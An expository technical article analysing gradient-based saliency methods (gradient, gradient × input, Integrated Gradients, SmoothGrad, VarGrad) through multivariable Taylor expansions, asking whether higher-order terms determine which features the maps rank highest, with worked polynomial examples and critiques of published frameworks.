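# Do higher-order Taylor terms determine which features saliency methods highlight?

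## Saliency maps, Taylor expansions and the question

A saliency map gives each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction of a neural network. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap the size of the image. In a text model, the features are words. Engineers use saliency maps to check which features a prediction depends on, for example whether a network that classifies X-rays responds to the lung or to a label in the corner of the film.

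Different methods for making these maps often highlight different features for the same network and input. One explanation is that the methods use different derivatives. The simplest method uses only first derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Other methods, on this account, also use second and higher derivatives, which measure how those rates change.

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2018, but they are still standard tools. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats gradient methods as fundamental. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists more than a dozen extensions of one of them, Integrated Gradients, and proposes another.

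### Which output to explain

A classifier is a function. It takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the value of feature i, and returns a raw score zₖ for every class k. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The third quantity is the cross-entropy loss used in training. It equals −log pₖ when k is the correct class, so it falls as the network assigns that class a higher probability. Saliency methods explain a single number, and researchers have used all three quantities. We write f for whichever one they choose.

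In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the raw class scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan assumed an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), Singla, Wallace and colleagues explained the loss. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still under debate. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes current methods for not clearly distinguishing the two, even though the choice affected their performance in its tests.

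A saliency map of a logit can rank features differently from a map of the softmax probability. Take two classes and two features, u and v, with logits z₁ = 3u + v and z₂ = 3u − v. The derivative of z₁ is 3 with respect to u and 1 with respect to v, so a map of the logit ranks u first. But u contributes equally to both logits, so it cancels out of the softmax. The probability of class 1 therefore depends only on v, and a map of the probability gives u a score of zero. More generally, Lerma and Lucas (2023) prove in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two networks can have identical probabilities and probability gradients but widely different logit gradients.

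Probability and loss are closer relatives. For the correct class, as Lerma and Lucas also show, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability multiplied by −1/pₖ. That factor is the same for every feature, so the two gradients rank features identically by size. The agreement ends with first derivatives, though. Differentiating once more gives

∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = −(1/pₖ) ∂²pₖ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + (1/pₖ²) (∂pₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂pₖ/∂xⱼ)

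and the last part has no counterpart in the probability. The logarithm has added curvature of its own. A claim about higher-order terms therefore means little until one knows which output it concerns.

### Five ways to score a feature

The gradient map is the starting point. Its score for feature i is the derivative of the output, taken at the input:

Gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A saliency map is meant to show which features the output is most sensitive to. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. If the score were linear in the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would give the ranking. A deep network is far from linear, so they used the weights of its best linear approximation near the image. They then took the absolute values of these weights and kept the largest across the colour channels for each pixel.

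Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The baseline is usually zero, which gives the method its name:

GIᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that gradient × input was first used to make maps sharper, but gives it a better justification as an estimate of how much a feature contributed, not just how sensitive the output is to it. The paper's example forecasts capital from two investments as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is larger for the second investment, at 10 against 1.05. If someone has put 100 into the first and 1 into the second, however, the contributions are 105 and 10, so the first ranks higher. Higher derivatives play no part in this reversal,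 since the function is linear.

Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the derivative at the input with the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients (IG) to credit features whose effect has levelled off by the time the input is reached. They use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. IG averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and multiplies this average of ½ by the distance of 2 to give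 x a score of 1.

IG's scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in output between the baseline b and the input x. This property is known as completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations along the path approximate the integral.

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over a cloud of points around the input. It adds random noise to the input m times and takes the mean of the resulting gradient maps:

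SGᵢ(x) = (1/m) Σₛ ∂f(x + εₛ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₛ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The aim is to remove the speckle that makes plain gradient maps hard to read. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivative for a single pixel along a short path between two images that a person could not tell apart, and found that it still varied widely. They concluded that a local average would be more informative than the value at any one point. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for them, with little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth.

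VarGrad takes the variance of the same noisy gradients in place of their mean:

VGᵢ(x) = (1/m) Σₛ (∂f(x + εₛ)/∂xᵢ)² − SGᵢ(x)²

VarGrad picks out the features whose derivatives change most when noise is added to the input. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the variance counterpart of SmoothGrad. If f is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives every feature zero, however large the feature's weight.

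None of the five formulas contains a second derivative. IG, SmoothGrad and VarGrad use gradients at more than one point. Higher derivatives appear when we use a Taylor expansion to rewrite those gradients in terms of derivatives at a single point.

### Taylor expansions in several variables

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point, the expansion point a. With d = x − a for the displacement from that point,

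f(x) = f(a) + Σᵢ dᵢ ∂f(a)/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼ ∂²f(a)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ + …

The first sum holds the first-order terms, which give the best linear approximation of f near a. The double sum holds the second-order terms. Their derivatives form an n × n table called the Hessian matrix, whose size measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes with the input. Third-order terms multiply three displacements, and so on. "Higher-order" means second order and above. Cutting the series short leaves an error, and the expansion requires a function with enough derivatives, which ReLU networks lack.

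Higher-order Taylor terms are either independent terms, which involve one feature, or interaction terms, which involve more than one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) splits the Hessian this way. The diagonal entries give independent terms such as ½dᵢ² ∂²f/∂xᵢ². The off-diagonal entries are multiplied by the displacements of two different features and give interaction terms. First-order terms are all independent.

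Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a network that recognises study rooms with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. In a Taylor expansion around an empty room, 3·book is a first-order independent term, and its credit belongs to the book. The other term is a third-order interaction, which becomes zero if the desk, the lamp or the book is absent. How to divide its credit among the three objects is a matter of choice. The share of a term that a method credits to a feature is called the feature's allocation weight. IG, for example, sets these weights by the features' exponents in the term.

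A function can have higher-order terms without having interactions. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) explain in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that an interaction exists when the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. Whether the features are correlated in the data is irrelevant. The function x₁² + x₂², for example, has second-order terms but no interactions. The paper shows that for any such additive function, IG gives each feature the change in its own part of the sum. Higher-order terms can therefore alter a map in a network without interactions, and an experiment that removes only interactions has not removed all the higher-order terms.

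### The same score at different expansion points

How much of a score counts as higher-order depends on the point around which the Taylor series is expanded. An example is f(x) = x², with input 1 and baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives the only feature a score of 1 because the derivative, 2x, averages 1 along the path.

If we expand at the baseline, the slope is 0, so the first-order contribution is 0. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order contribution is ½ · 2 · 1² = 1. In this expansion, the IG score consists entirely of higher-order terms.

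Now expand at the input. The slope there is 2, and stepping back to the baseline means a displacement of −1:

f(0) = f(1) + 2·(−1) + ½·2·(−1)² = 1 − 2 + 1

If we reverse the signs to describe the rise from 0 to 1, the first-order contribution is 2 and the second-order contribution is −1. The first-order part is exactly gradient × input, and the second-order part reduces it to the right total. We can also expand at the midpoint, ½, where the slope is 1 and the second-order contributions from the two ends cancel.

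| Expansion point | First-order contribution | Second-order contribution | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input, 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The function and its IG score are the same in every row, and only the way the score is divided among Taylor terms differs. The choice of point also matters if one approximates IG with a single gradient instead of an integral. A gradient taken at the input gives gradient × input, which is 2 here, and a gradient taken at the baseline gives the first-order Taylor term there, which is 0. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, connect gradient methods, IG and Taylor expansions along these lines, and argue that researchers have been careless about which baseline each method implies.

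Some papers are inconsistent about the expansion point. In 2021, Deng and colleagues set up their framework with an expansion at the input but stated their result on IG for an expansion at the baseline. Their 2023 paper defines every Taylor term by derivatives at the baseline, but its theorem on gradient × input uses the derivative at the input and treats it as one of those terms. For x² at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the term as defined is 0, while gradient × input is 2. A reader who trusts the theorem will conclude that gradient × input contains no higher-order effects, although in this example its value comes entirely from higher-order terms of the expansion at the baseline.

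### The 2018 conjecture

The idea that higher derivatives explain better saliency maps goes back to a workshop paper, *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018). Seo and colleagues wanted to know why SmoothGrad and VarGrad produce cleaner maps than the plain gradient, which Smilkov and colleagues had attributed to averaging. Seo and colleagues expanded the noisy gradients around the input and found that SmoothGrad is approximately the gradient map plus a series of higher derivatives, while VarGrad is a series of higher derivatives alone. They took the explained output to be a softmax probability and assumed it was smooth.

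From there they "cautiously" proposed that higher-order derivatives and sensible explanations may be correlated. They were right to be cautious, because their evidence was that two methods whose series contain higher derivatives also produce better-looking maps on sample images with one network, Inception v3. Both methods also use noise, and the paper includes no case in which the derivatives vary while the noise is held fixed. The conjecture also concerns how good a map is, and higher-order terms could change which features a map highlights without improving it.

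Seo and colleagues did not test the idea because, they wrote, calculating their series directly is "numerically intractable". The number of terms grows rapidly with the order, and each needs its own derivative. Inception v3 normally takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 input values. For one such image, the Hessian has about 36 billion distinct entries, and there are about 3 quadrillion distinct third derivatives. The difficulty lies in computing the terms one by one. Their combined effect can take little computation to obtain. SmoothGrad needs about 50 gradients, and the product of the Hessian with a single vector, which Singla and colleagues used a year later, takes about as much computation as one gradient.

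A table in the same paper lists IG as having no higher-order term, whereas both papers by Deng and colleagues describe IG as having terms of every order. These descriptions are compatible because Seo and colleagues looked at the formula as written, which contains only first derivatives, while Deng and colleagues looked at the terms that result from expanding all those derivatives at the baseline.

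### Three senses of "determine"

Whether higher-order terms "determine" a saliency map depends on what the word means, and it can mean at least three things. A function of two features makes them easy to tell apart:

f(u, v) = 2u + v + 3v²

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The function is additive, so IG gives each feature the change in its own part of the function, which is 2 for u and 4 for v. The map therefore ranks v first.

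The weakest sense of "determine" is representation, which requires only that the map can be written with higher-order terms. The IG map meets this requirement here, since its value of 4 for v is a first-order 1 plus a second-order 3. But so does nearly any map of a smooth function, including the plain gradient. The derivative for v at the input is 7, which expands around the baseline as a first-order 1 plus a second-order 6. Representation by itself therefore cannot explain why IG and the gradient map disagree.

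In a stricter sense, based on removal, the higher-order terms determine the map if deleting them changes the ranking of the features. Ranking is a natural criterion because Simonyan and colleagues set out to obtain one, and Adebayo and colleagues call it the key utility of such a map and compare maps by the correlation between their rankings. Deleting the second-order term from the expansion at the baseline changes the scores to 2 for u and 1 for v, which reverses their order. If the term were ½v² instead of 3v², v would score 1.5 with it and 1 without it, and u would rank first either way. Higher-order terms can therefore change the scores without deciding what the map highlights. The result also depends on the expansion point. Expanding the original function at the input and keeping only the first-order terms gives scores of 2 for u and 7 for v. This ranks v first, as IG does, so deleting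 the higher-order terms there does not change the ranking.

In the strongest sense, higher-order terms determine the map if changing them in the network itself, with everything else fixed, changes the map. Replacing 3v² with ½v² inside the function is an intervention of this kind, and it lowers the IG score of v from 4 to 1.5, which is below the score of u. The gradient at the baseline stays the same, but the gradient for v at the input falls from 7 to 2, and the output falls from 6 to 3.5.

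## How gradients and Integrated Gradients divide up the Taylor terms

Each Taylor term in the function 2u + v + 3v² involves only one feature, so that feature clearly gets the credit for the term. An interaction term such as uv has to be divided between u and v, and saliency methods divide it differently.

IG and gradient × input are both linear, meaning a feature's score for a sum of functions is the sum of its scores for each function. We can therefore apply each method to one Taylor term at a time, see how much of the term each feature gets, and add up each feature's scores across terms.

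### The share under Integrated Gradients

Let dᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ be the distance of feature i from the baseline. A term in the expansion at the baseline has the form

T = c · d₁^k₁ · d₂^k₂ · … · dₙ^kₙ

Here c is a constant that comes from a derivative at the baseline, and kᵢ is the power of feature i, which is zero if the feature is absent from the term. The powers add up to K, the order of the term. In d₁²d₂, for example, the powers are 2 and 1, and K is 3.

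IG's score for feature i follows in three steps:

1. Differentiate the term with respect to xᵢ. This brings down a factor of kᵢ and removes one factor of dᵢ, so the derivative at the input is kᵢT/dᵢ.
2. Move to a point part of the way along the line from the baseline, where every distance has shrunk from dᵢ to αdᵢ. The derivative contains K − 1 such distances, so it shrinks to α^(K−1) · kᵢT/dᵢ.
3. Average over α from 0 to 1 and multiply by dᵢ. The average of α^(K−1) is 1/K, and the dᵢ cancels.

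The result is

IGᵢ(T) = kᵢT ∫₀¹ α^(K−1) dα = (kᵢ/K) T

IG's allocation weight is therefore kᵢ/K. In d₁²d₂, feature 1 gets two thirds of the term and feature 2 gets one third. In an independent term, kᵢ equals K, so the one feature involved gets the whole term. The weights for any term sum to one, so completeness holds for each term.

This rule also holds when we expand at the input, although the terms change. The displacements then run from the input to the baseline, and the terms add up to f(b) − f(x). If we follow the line from the input, the same three steps give feature i the share kᵢ/K, with the sign reversed because IG explains f(x) − f(b). Deng and colleagues proved the rule in 2021 with an expansion at the input and again in 2023 with an expansion at the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive it for single terms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients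 Attribution Method*.

Most networks have infinitely many Taylor terms, and adding them up is legitimate only if the series converges to the function all along the line from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume this for every analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. But a series can converge near the baseline and diverge further out. In a two-class classifier, for example, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits. If z grows linearly from 0 at the baseline, the series converges only while z is below π, which corresponds to a probability of about 96 per cent. For a more confident prediction, the terms grow without limit and their weighted sum is undefined, although the IG integral is still well defined.

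### Gradient × input contains the same terms

Gradient × input needs only the first of the three steps. The derivative of the term at the input is kᵢT/dᵢ, and multiplying by dᵢ gives

GIᵢ(T) = kᵢT

With the usual zero baseline, dᵢ is xᵢ. In an expansion at the baseline, the method contains terms of every order, although it has a reputation as a first-order method. A term of order K adds K times its own value to the map, so the method overcounts higher-order terms and the scores generally do not add up to the change in output.

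The two methods are easy to compare if we group the baseline terms by order. Let Sᵢ(K) be the sum of kᵢT over all terms of order K. Then

GIᵢ = Sᵢ(1) + Sᵢ(2) + Sᵢ(3) + …

IGᵢ = Sᵢ(1) + ½Sᵢ(2) + ⅓Sᵢ(3) + …

Within each order, gradient × input and IG divide the credit among the features in the same proportions. They differ only in how heavily they weight each order, and IG gives the higher orders less weight. This counts against the idea that IG highlights different features because it takes in higher-order terms that the gradient leaves out. For example, for f = 2u + v³ at the input (1, 1), IG scores u at 2 and v at 1, while gradient × input scores them at 2 and 3. The third-order term v³ is why gradient × input ranks v first.

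Expanding at the input reverses the description, as it did for x². IG then differs from gradient × input only by including the higher-order terms. So the claim that "IG uses higher-order terms and the gradient does not" depends on the expansion point as much as on the methods.

### A worked example

Deng and colleagues illustrate the rule for IG with a polynomial in three features:

g = x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂x₃²

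At the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each of the six terms equals 1 and the output is 6. The table below gives the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ from each term, including Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched from baseline to input, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. An interaction term stays at zero until the last of its features is switched. Each of its features is last equally often, so they share the term equally, whatever their powers.

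| Term | Gradient × input | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| x₂² | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| x₃³ | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| x₁²x₂ | 2, 1, 0 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃² | 1, 1, 2 | ¼, ¼, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| **Total** | **5, 5, 5** | **2.42, 2.08, 1.50** | **2.33, 2.33, 1.33** |

Gradient × input gives all three features the same score, IG ranks x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃, and the Shapley value ties x₁ and x₂. Deleting every higher-order baseline term leaves only the first row, and all three methods then produce the same map, (1, 0, 0). The higher-order terms therefore matter here in the removal sense.

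The ranking also depends on how a method divides the higher-order terms among the features. IG and the Shapley value both distribute all six terms in full, and they agree on the first four rows. Their attributions to x₁ and x₂ differ only because they divide x₁²x₂ differently.

### The Taylor framework and its principles

The most ambitious attempt to describe saliency methods in these terms is a series of three papers, beginning with *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020). Deng, Zou and colleagues replace the network with its Taylor polynomial and ask how each method distributes the polynomial's terms. A score is then a weighted sum of terms, and methods differ in their weights. The 2020 paper covers seven methods, and the two later papers cover fourteen.

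The framework also serves to judge the methods. In 2020 and 2021 the principles were as follows:

- **Low approximation error:** the terms that a method uses should add up to nearly the whole change in output.
- **Correct assignment:** each independent term should go to its own feature, and each interaction term should go only to the features in it, with nothing left over.
- **An unbiased baseline:** no feature should be much further from its baseline value than the others.

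In 2023, Deng and colleagues dropped the principle about baselines and split the one about correct assignment into two. Under these two principles, a method must not credit unrelated features and must allocate each term completely.

IG does well under both sets of principles. In 2020 Deng and colleagues wrote that it "correctly assigns the interactive terms" and called it a superior method, though they saw the choice of baseline as its weak point. In 2023 IG and the Shapley value both satisfied all three revised principles. Numerical checks on small networks support the formulas but don't establish whether the shares are right.

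One result from 2023 makes it clearer what the shares are shares of. Deng and colleagues prove that all the interaction terms for a given set of features add up to a quantity called the Harsanyi dividend, which requires no derivatives. For two features it is

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

In the polynomial above, with x₃ held at zero, this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which matches x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂. So once we have chosen a baseline, the function determines the size of an interaction, and we can measure it by switching features on and off. The Shapley value depends only on this total, which it divides equally among the interacting features, while IG also depends on the powers of those features in the terms that make up the total.

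### Does Integrated Gradients handle interactions correctly?

In this framework, an allocation counts as correct if the shares of each term add up to one and go only to features in that term. Even a rule that arbitrarily gives all of x₁x₂ to x₁ would pass. Deng and colleagues (2021) accept that the allocations of IG and the Shapley value are both "reasonable in logic", and Deng and colleagues (2023) add that passing the principles does not make a method ideal. IG is correct in the sense that it allocates every interaction term in full to the features involved, but this does not show that kᵢ/K is the right way to divide a term.

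The principles have also been applied inconsistently. DeepLIFT passes the change in output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it at each neuron in proportion to how much each input changed the neuron's weighted sum. In 2020 Deng and colleagues expressed a feature's share as its own first-order term plus a proportional part of all the higher-order terms. They objected that this "obviously fails to distinguish the high-order contributions of different features". A year later, they proved that DeepLIFT at a single layer is the same as IG and judged that it satisfied the principles.

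The two formulas give the same allocation, but it counted as acceptable under the framework in only one of the two notations. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of two inputs, 10 and 2, so that its output is 144. Its Taylor expansion at a zero baseline has no first-order term, and the 2020 formula gives the first input 10/12 of 144, which is 120. IG also gives the first input 120, made up of its own square, 100, and 20 from half of the interaction term, 2 · 10 · 2 = 40.

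How occlusion divides up the Taylor terms depends on the expansion point. Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline value and records how much the output falls. In 2020, Deng and colleagues found that it "fails to attribute the interactive terms". In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that it gives every interaction term in full to every feature involved. The findings differ because the 2020 paper expanded at the input and the 2023 paper expanded at the baseline.

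The function f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is enough to see why. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion scores x₁ at 1, and x₂ likewise. The expansion at the input is

x₁x₂ = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

When we occlude x₁ alone, x₂ − 1 is still zero, so the interaction term on the right vanishes and the whole drop of 1 comes from the first-order term x₁ − 1. If we expand at the baseline instead, the only term is the interaction x₁x₂, and occlusion removes all of it, so the same score comes entirely from an interaction. Whether a method "includes interactions" therefore depends on the expansion point.

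The mismatched expansion point in Deng and colleagues' 2023 theorem on gradient × input also affects their assessment of the method. They conclude that gradient × input ignores the higher-order terms, and so fails on approximation error, but completely allocates the terms it does use. If every term is taken from the expansion at the baseline, gradient × input includes all orders but fails on complete allocation, because it counts each order-K term K times.

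Deng and colleagues' advice on images has a similar flaw. IG's share kᵢ/K depends on powers, not pixel values, so IG splits x₁x₂ equally even if x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 2. Yet they warn that IG may be biased because, according to their theorem, it usually gives more of an interaction to pixels with larger values, such as white ones. They suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better. IG is biased against black pixels when the baseline is black, but this is because a black pixel is then at zero distance from the baseline, so every term that involves it is zero. The Shapley value also gives that pixel zero, since switching it on changes nothing.

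### Higher-order functions with the same ranking

IG and gradient × input rank features the same way whenever a function has terms of only one order, as they should if they differ only in how they weight each order. This also holds for a wider class of functions than polynomials.

A function F is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number a multiplies the output by a^k:

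F(ax) = a^k F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that each derivative is homogeneous of degree k − 1. The gradient at a point αx on the line from a zero baseline is therefore α^(k−1) times the gradient at the input, and for any positive k

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ ∫₀¹ α^(k−1) dα = (1/k) · xᵢ ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ = GIᵢ(x)/k

Every feature's score is divided by the same number, so the ranking is identical, whether k is 1 or 100.

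The function F = x₁³ + 5x₁x₂² equals 18 at the input (2, 1). Its Taylor expansion around the zero baseline has only third-order terms, so its first-order part is zero.

| Map | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 17 | 20 | x₂ |
| Gradient × input | 34 | 20 | x₁ |
| IG | 11.33 | 6.67 | x₁ |
| First-order baseline terms only | 0 | 0 | neither |

IG and the plain gradient rank the features differently here because IG multiplies the gradient by the input. This multiplication reverses the ranking, and averaging the gradient along the line then changes only the scale. The function contains only higher-order terms, but they do not cause the disagreement. A comparison between IG and a plain gradient map that ignores the multiplication can therefore attribute an effect to higher-order terms that they did not have.

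Removing the higher-order terms would still reduce the IG map to zero, as the last row shows. So higher-order terms can produce an entire IG map without making its ranking of features differ from that of gradient × input. For a smooth function, the rankings can differ only if the function mixes terms of different orders, as 2u + v³ does.

For a homogeneous function, IG should therefore rank features the same way as gradient × input, whether IG is described as having no higher-order part, as Seo and colleagues do, or as having terms of every order, as Deng and colleagues do. This holds even if the function has no Taylor series at the baseline. For example, the length √(x₁² + x₂²) has no gradient at zero, but it is homogeneous of degree 1, so IG and gradient × input give its inputs exactly the same scores. The logits of a ReLU network without bias terms behave the same way.

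### Why kᵢ/K and not another share?

IG averages the gradient along a straight line from baseline to input, but other routes are possible. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), we could raise x₁ from 0 to 1 first and then x₂. The function stays at 0 while x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. In the opposite order, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Averaging the attributions from these two routes gives the Shapley values, ½ for each feature, whereas the straight line gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂.

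All of these routes satisfy the most common requirements for a saliency method, since they are linear and complete and give zero to a feature that has no effect on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that further conditions single out IG, but other researchers found counterexamples. To repair the argument, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of several sets of axioms singles out IG.

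One set of axioms applies to methods that follow a single path along which no feature reverses direction. Such a method must be IG if it treats interchangeable features alike and is unaffected by changes of unit, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another set applies more widely and relies on proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's score must be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (10, 2), the output is 1,728. IG divides it into 1,440 and 288, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 1,360 and 368. A third set replaces proportionality with a rule that compares slopes. If one function never rises faster in feature i than another does in feature j, then feature i's score per unit of change must not be larger than feature j's.

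Proportionality comes from the theory of cost sharing, where it clearly makes sense for investors who put money into the same fund. It seems less natural for explaining a model, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit, because pixels aren't interchangeable the way money is.

Their last characterization bears most directly on Taylor terms. It shows that IG is the only method that divides single terms among the features by the rule kᵢ/K and gives longer and longer Taylor polynomials scores that approach its score for the function itself. This is a useful description of IG, but it cannot justify the kᵢ/K rule because it assumes that rule.

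Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an example to argue for IG's split. In the term d₁¹⁰⁰d₂, with both distances equal to 2, the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call this naive and prefer IG's split, which gives the first feature 100/101 and the second 1/101, because the first feature enters the multiplication a hundred times. Their intuition is appealing, but there is also a strong case for an equal split, since the term is zero without the second feature.

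The powers can also depend on how the data is recorded. A model that calculates the volume of a box with a square floor could use the side of the floor and the height as its features. The volume is then side² × height, and IG gives the height one third of the credit. If the first feature is the floor area instead, the volume is area × height, and IG gives the height one half, even though the box and the empty baseline are the same. The Shapley value gives the height one half each time, because it only compares outputs with a feature on or off. IG's invariance to units does not prevent this, because squaring is not a change of unit. Image data raises the same issue, because files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

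An alternative is to avoid dividing interactions among single features and to report scores for pairs. Butler and colleagues do this by applying IG twice. They treat IG for feature i as an operator, Aᵢ, which turns the function f into a new function, the score of feature i at each input. Applying a second operator divides that score again:

aᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼf

These second-order attributions match those of an earlier method, Integrated Hessians. Summing them over j gives the ordinary IG score of feature i. For an additive function, the scores for all pairs of different features are zero.

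Under the rule for IG, the first operator multiplies a Taylor term by kⱼ/K and the second by kᵢ/K, so the pair (i, j) gets kᵢkⱼ/K² of the term. The term x₁x₂ is split equally among the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), so half of this pure interaction goes to entries that pair a feature with itself. In the polynomial from the worked example, x₁'s IG score of 2.42 breaks down into 1.76 for x₁ with itself, 0.53 with x₂ and 0.13 with x₃, although x₁'s only independent term is worth 1. "Second-order" also means something different here than in a Taylor expansion. The linear function f = x₁ has no second-order Taylor term, but its second-order attribution a₁₁ is the entire score.

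Pair scores are still informative about which features interact. Butler and colleagues tested this with a known function of eight features:

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

They drew 500 noisy samples, fitted a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) to them, and computed first-, second- and third-order attributions. The feature pairs with sizeable scores matched the products in the formula. They also applied the method to a model of house prices in Taipei, where the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude appeared to act jointly. The first test had a known answer for which features interact, but neither test had a known answer for how much credit each feature should get.

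*TaylorPODA* (2025) builds on the framework of Deng and colleagues but makes the shares of interaction terms adjustable, so that users can tune them to a goal of their own. In the worked example, the three independent terms give each feature a score of 1, and the scores then depend on how the three interaction terms are divided. If the shares of each term can take any values from zero to one that add up to one, x₁ and x₂ can each score anything between 1 and 4. The third feature appears in only one interaction and cannot score above 2. The Taylor terms therefore prevent x₃ from ranking first alone, but the choice of shares determines whether x₁ or x₂ ranks higher.

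## Noise-averaged gradients as series of higher derivatives

SmoothGrad and VarGrad, unlike IG, have no baseline and sample gradients only around the input, so the input is the natural expansion point. The noise level σ determines the weight of each Taylor term. Seo and colleagues base their conjecture about higher derivatives on two theorems that use this expansion, one for each method.

### The two theorems

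For one noisy copy of the input, the Taylor expansion of feature i's derivative Gᵢ is

Gᵢ(x + ε) = Gᵢ + Σⱼ εⱼ ∂Gᵢ/∂xⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ εⱼεₖ ∂²Gᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ + …

where all derivatives on the right are taken at x. SmoothGrad averages this over many copies. Gaussian noise is as often negative as positive, so every term with an odd number of noise factors averages to zero. The product εⱼεₖ averages to σ² if j and k are the same feature and to zero otherwise. That leaves

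SGᵢ ≈ Gᵢ + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²Gᵢ/∂xⱼ² + (σ⁴/8) Σⱼ Σₖ ∂⁴Gᵢ/∂xⱼ²∂xₖ² + …

SmoothGrad is thus the gradient plus its even-order derivatives, which are the third, fifth and later odd derivatives of f. The second derivatives average out, so for any quadratic function, including an interaction such as uv, SmoothGrad converges to the plain gradient map as the number of samples grows. A method that adds the Hessian to a map therefore adds second-order terms that SmoothGrad removes.

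The second theorem concerns the variance. Gᵢ is the same in every noisy copy, so it contributes nothing to VarGrad. At low noise the largest remaining part comes from the terms with one noise factor:

VGᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)² + terms in σ⁴ and above

VarGrad therefore begins with the squared entries in feature i's row of the Hessian, which SmoothGrad lacks.

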